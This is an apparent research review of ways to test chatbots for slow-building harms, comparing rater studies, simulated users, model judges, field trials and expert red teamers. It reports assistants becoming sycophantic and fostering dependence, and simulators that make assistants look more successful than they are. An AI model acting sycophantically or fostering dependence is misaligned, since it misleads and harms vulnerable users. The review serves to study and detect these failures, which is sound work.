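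### Harms that take weeks

More testers can't always make up for a short test. If each day of use carried a 0.5% chance of a certain harm, 100 people testing for one day would be as likely to encounter it as one person testing for 100 days (39% in both cases). But if the harm appears only after two weeks of nightly conversations, a one-day test will miss it however many people take part.

The studies of disagreement used very short exchanges.

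| Study | People | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and colleagues (DICES) | 104 | Other people's conversations, of up to five turns |
| Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | 1,500 | Their own conversations, averaging 3.4 turns |
| Petrova and colleagues | 23,404 | Their own conversations, typically six turns |
| Li and colleagues (PluriHarms) | 100 | Single prompts, without a reply |

None of these studies could have detected dependence, however well their participants represented the public. They also didn't select participants by how heavily they used chatbots, so they provide only indirect evidence that heavy users would find different problems.

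In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that standard tests measure only an assistant's immediate output and miss the longer-term effects of using it.

### How well simulated users match real ones

Simulated users could in principle get through months of conversation overnight. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that they can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in conversations with a definite task. To test for behavioural harms, the simulator also has to react to flattery and disagreement as a person would.

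Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this on about 1,800 real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant clearly agreed or disagreed with an opinion the user had stated. Several models read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. The table shows how often the next message disputed what the assistant said.

| Who wrote the next message | After the assistant disagreed | After the assistant agreed |
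|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users objected more often when the assistant disagreed with them. When Luna played the user, it objected equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed, because it responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

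A real user whom a chatbot flatters about a mistaken belief may keep the belief and ask for more, while Luna would correct the mistake and end the exchange that the test was meant to examine. This is a serious fault in a test for sycophancy. The larger Claude models responded to disagreement more like people but argued far too often, though the Claude results rest on only about 200 conversations. Models labelled all the messages, and one of two alternative labelling models found almost no difference between Luna and real users in this respect.

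*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did, so assistants seemed more successful with them than with people.

Giving a simulator a real person's profile helps only partly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to compare four models, and had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated group ranked the models in much the same order as the real one. But the simulators predicted a person's choices much less accurately than that person's own repeated choices did, and the simulated people were more alike than the real ones. A developer could use simulators to compare two versions of an assistant overall,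 but they are least reliable for finding a fault that affects a few unusual people.

Simulating a longer period doesn't solve this. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) simulates 20 pupils who could consult a chatbot over 50 days. In all ten versions of the classroom, an affirming chatbot left pupils less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than pupils without one. However, the program's rules raised self-reliance whenever a pupil dealt with a worry without the chatbot, so the rules produced part of the result. Tamai and Dan say that their figures don't measure effects on people.

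Models are also unreliable judges of the replies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judging model accounted for 43.8% of the variation in scores on a standard safety benchmark. When Saakyan and colleagues had four models predict how raters from different cultural blocs would judge an item, the models didn't reliably beat always answering "unsafe". They were more useful for picking out items people were likely to disagree on, which could help a company decide where to spend money on human raters.

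### Real histories and monitoring after release

Developers can test how prolonged use affects an assistant without waiting for it to happen. They can load weeks of a consenting user's conversations and check the next reply, much as Jain and colleagues did when they found that conversation history made several models more sycophantic. This would catch an assistant that has gradually come to agree with everything, but it wouldn't show how those weeks had affected the user.

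Learning how often an assistant fails in real use requires observing that use. Schwartz and colleagues recommend field testing, which means studying people as they use a system in its normal setting. Red teamers would look for ways an assistant can fail, and field testers would measure how often it does. The paper doesn't show that this approach would catch more harm.

Field tests can be large enough to detect rare problems. Suppose a new version of ChatGPT raised the share of weekly users who show signs of heightened attachment from 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate, to 0.20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, OpenAI would need to randomly assign about 110,000 users to the old version and as many to the new one. The two groups together would be fewer than one in 3,000 of its weekly users, but far more people than any laboratory trial could recruit. Random assignment would also show whether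 the new version caused the rise.

With monitoring, some users are harmed before anyone notices. Company records also can't show whether a user who stopped writing to the chatbot has recovered, switched to another product or died. Monitoring would need follow-up questions to a sample of users, including those who have left.

### The case for experts

Many safety specialists prefer a few skilled testers to a large panel of typical users, because finding the worst thing an assistant can do takes persistence and knowledge of how models fail. A specialist with a 5% chance of finding the fault described earlier would be over 12 times as likely to find it as a randomly chosen adult, even if the specialist didn't resemble the people it affects. But a specialist who has never thought of that kind of fault may have no chance of finding it.

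Experts may also recognise harm that other people miss. In 30% of the conversations in DICES, safety experts said the conversation was unsafe while the majority of raters said it was safe. The reverse happened in only 4%. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so some of this gap may reflect company policy rather than better judgement. A majority vote can also hide a minority of raters who saw the same problem as the experts.

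The argument for clinicians is stronger when users enjoy what harms them. Li and colleagues found that raters scored prompts involving crime or danger to children as more harmful than prompts involving psychological harm. In the 2026 experiment by Kirk and colleagues, training a model on the preferences of PRISM's unusually diverse participants made it more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. The returning participants preferred it to the untrained version. A diverse panel can therefore make sycophancy worse if its members only vote for the answers they like.

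This is a good reason not to let heavy users decide alone what counts as harm, but they can still help find it. They could use an assistant normally for a month and share the conversations they are willing to, and clinicians could then judge those conversations for harm. The clinicians would also need to talk to the users, because a transcript may show that a chatbot encouraged someone to avoid a friend, but not whether the friend was abusive or whether the two are still in touch.
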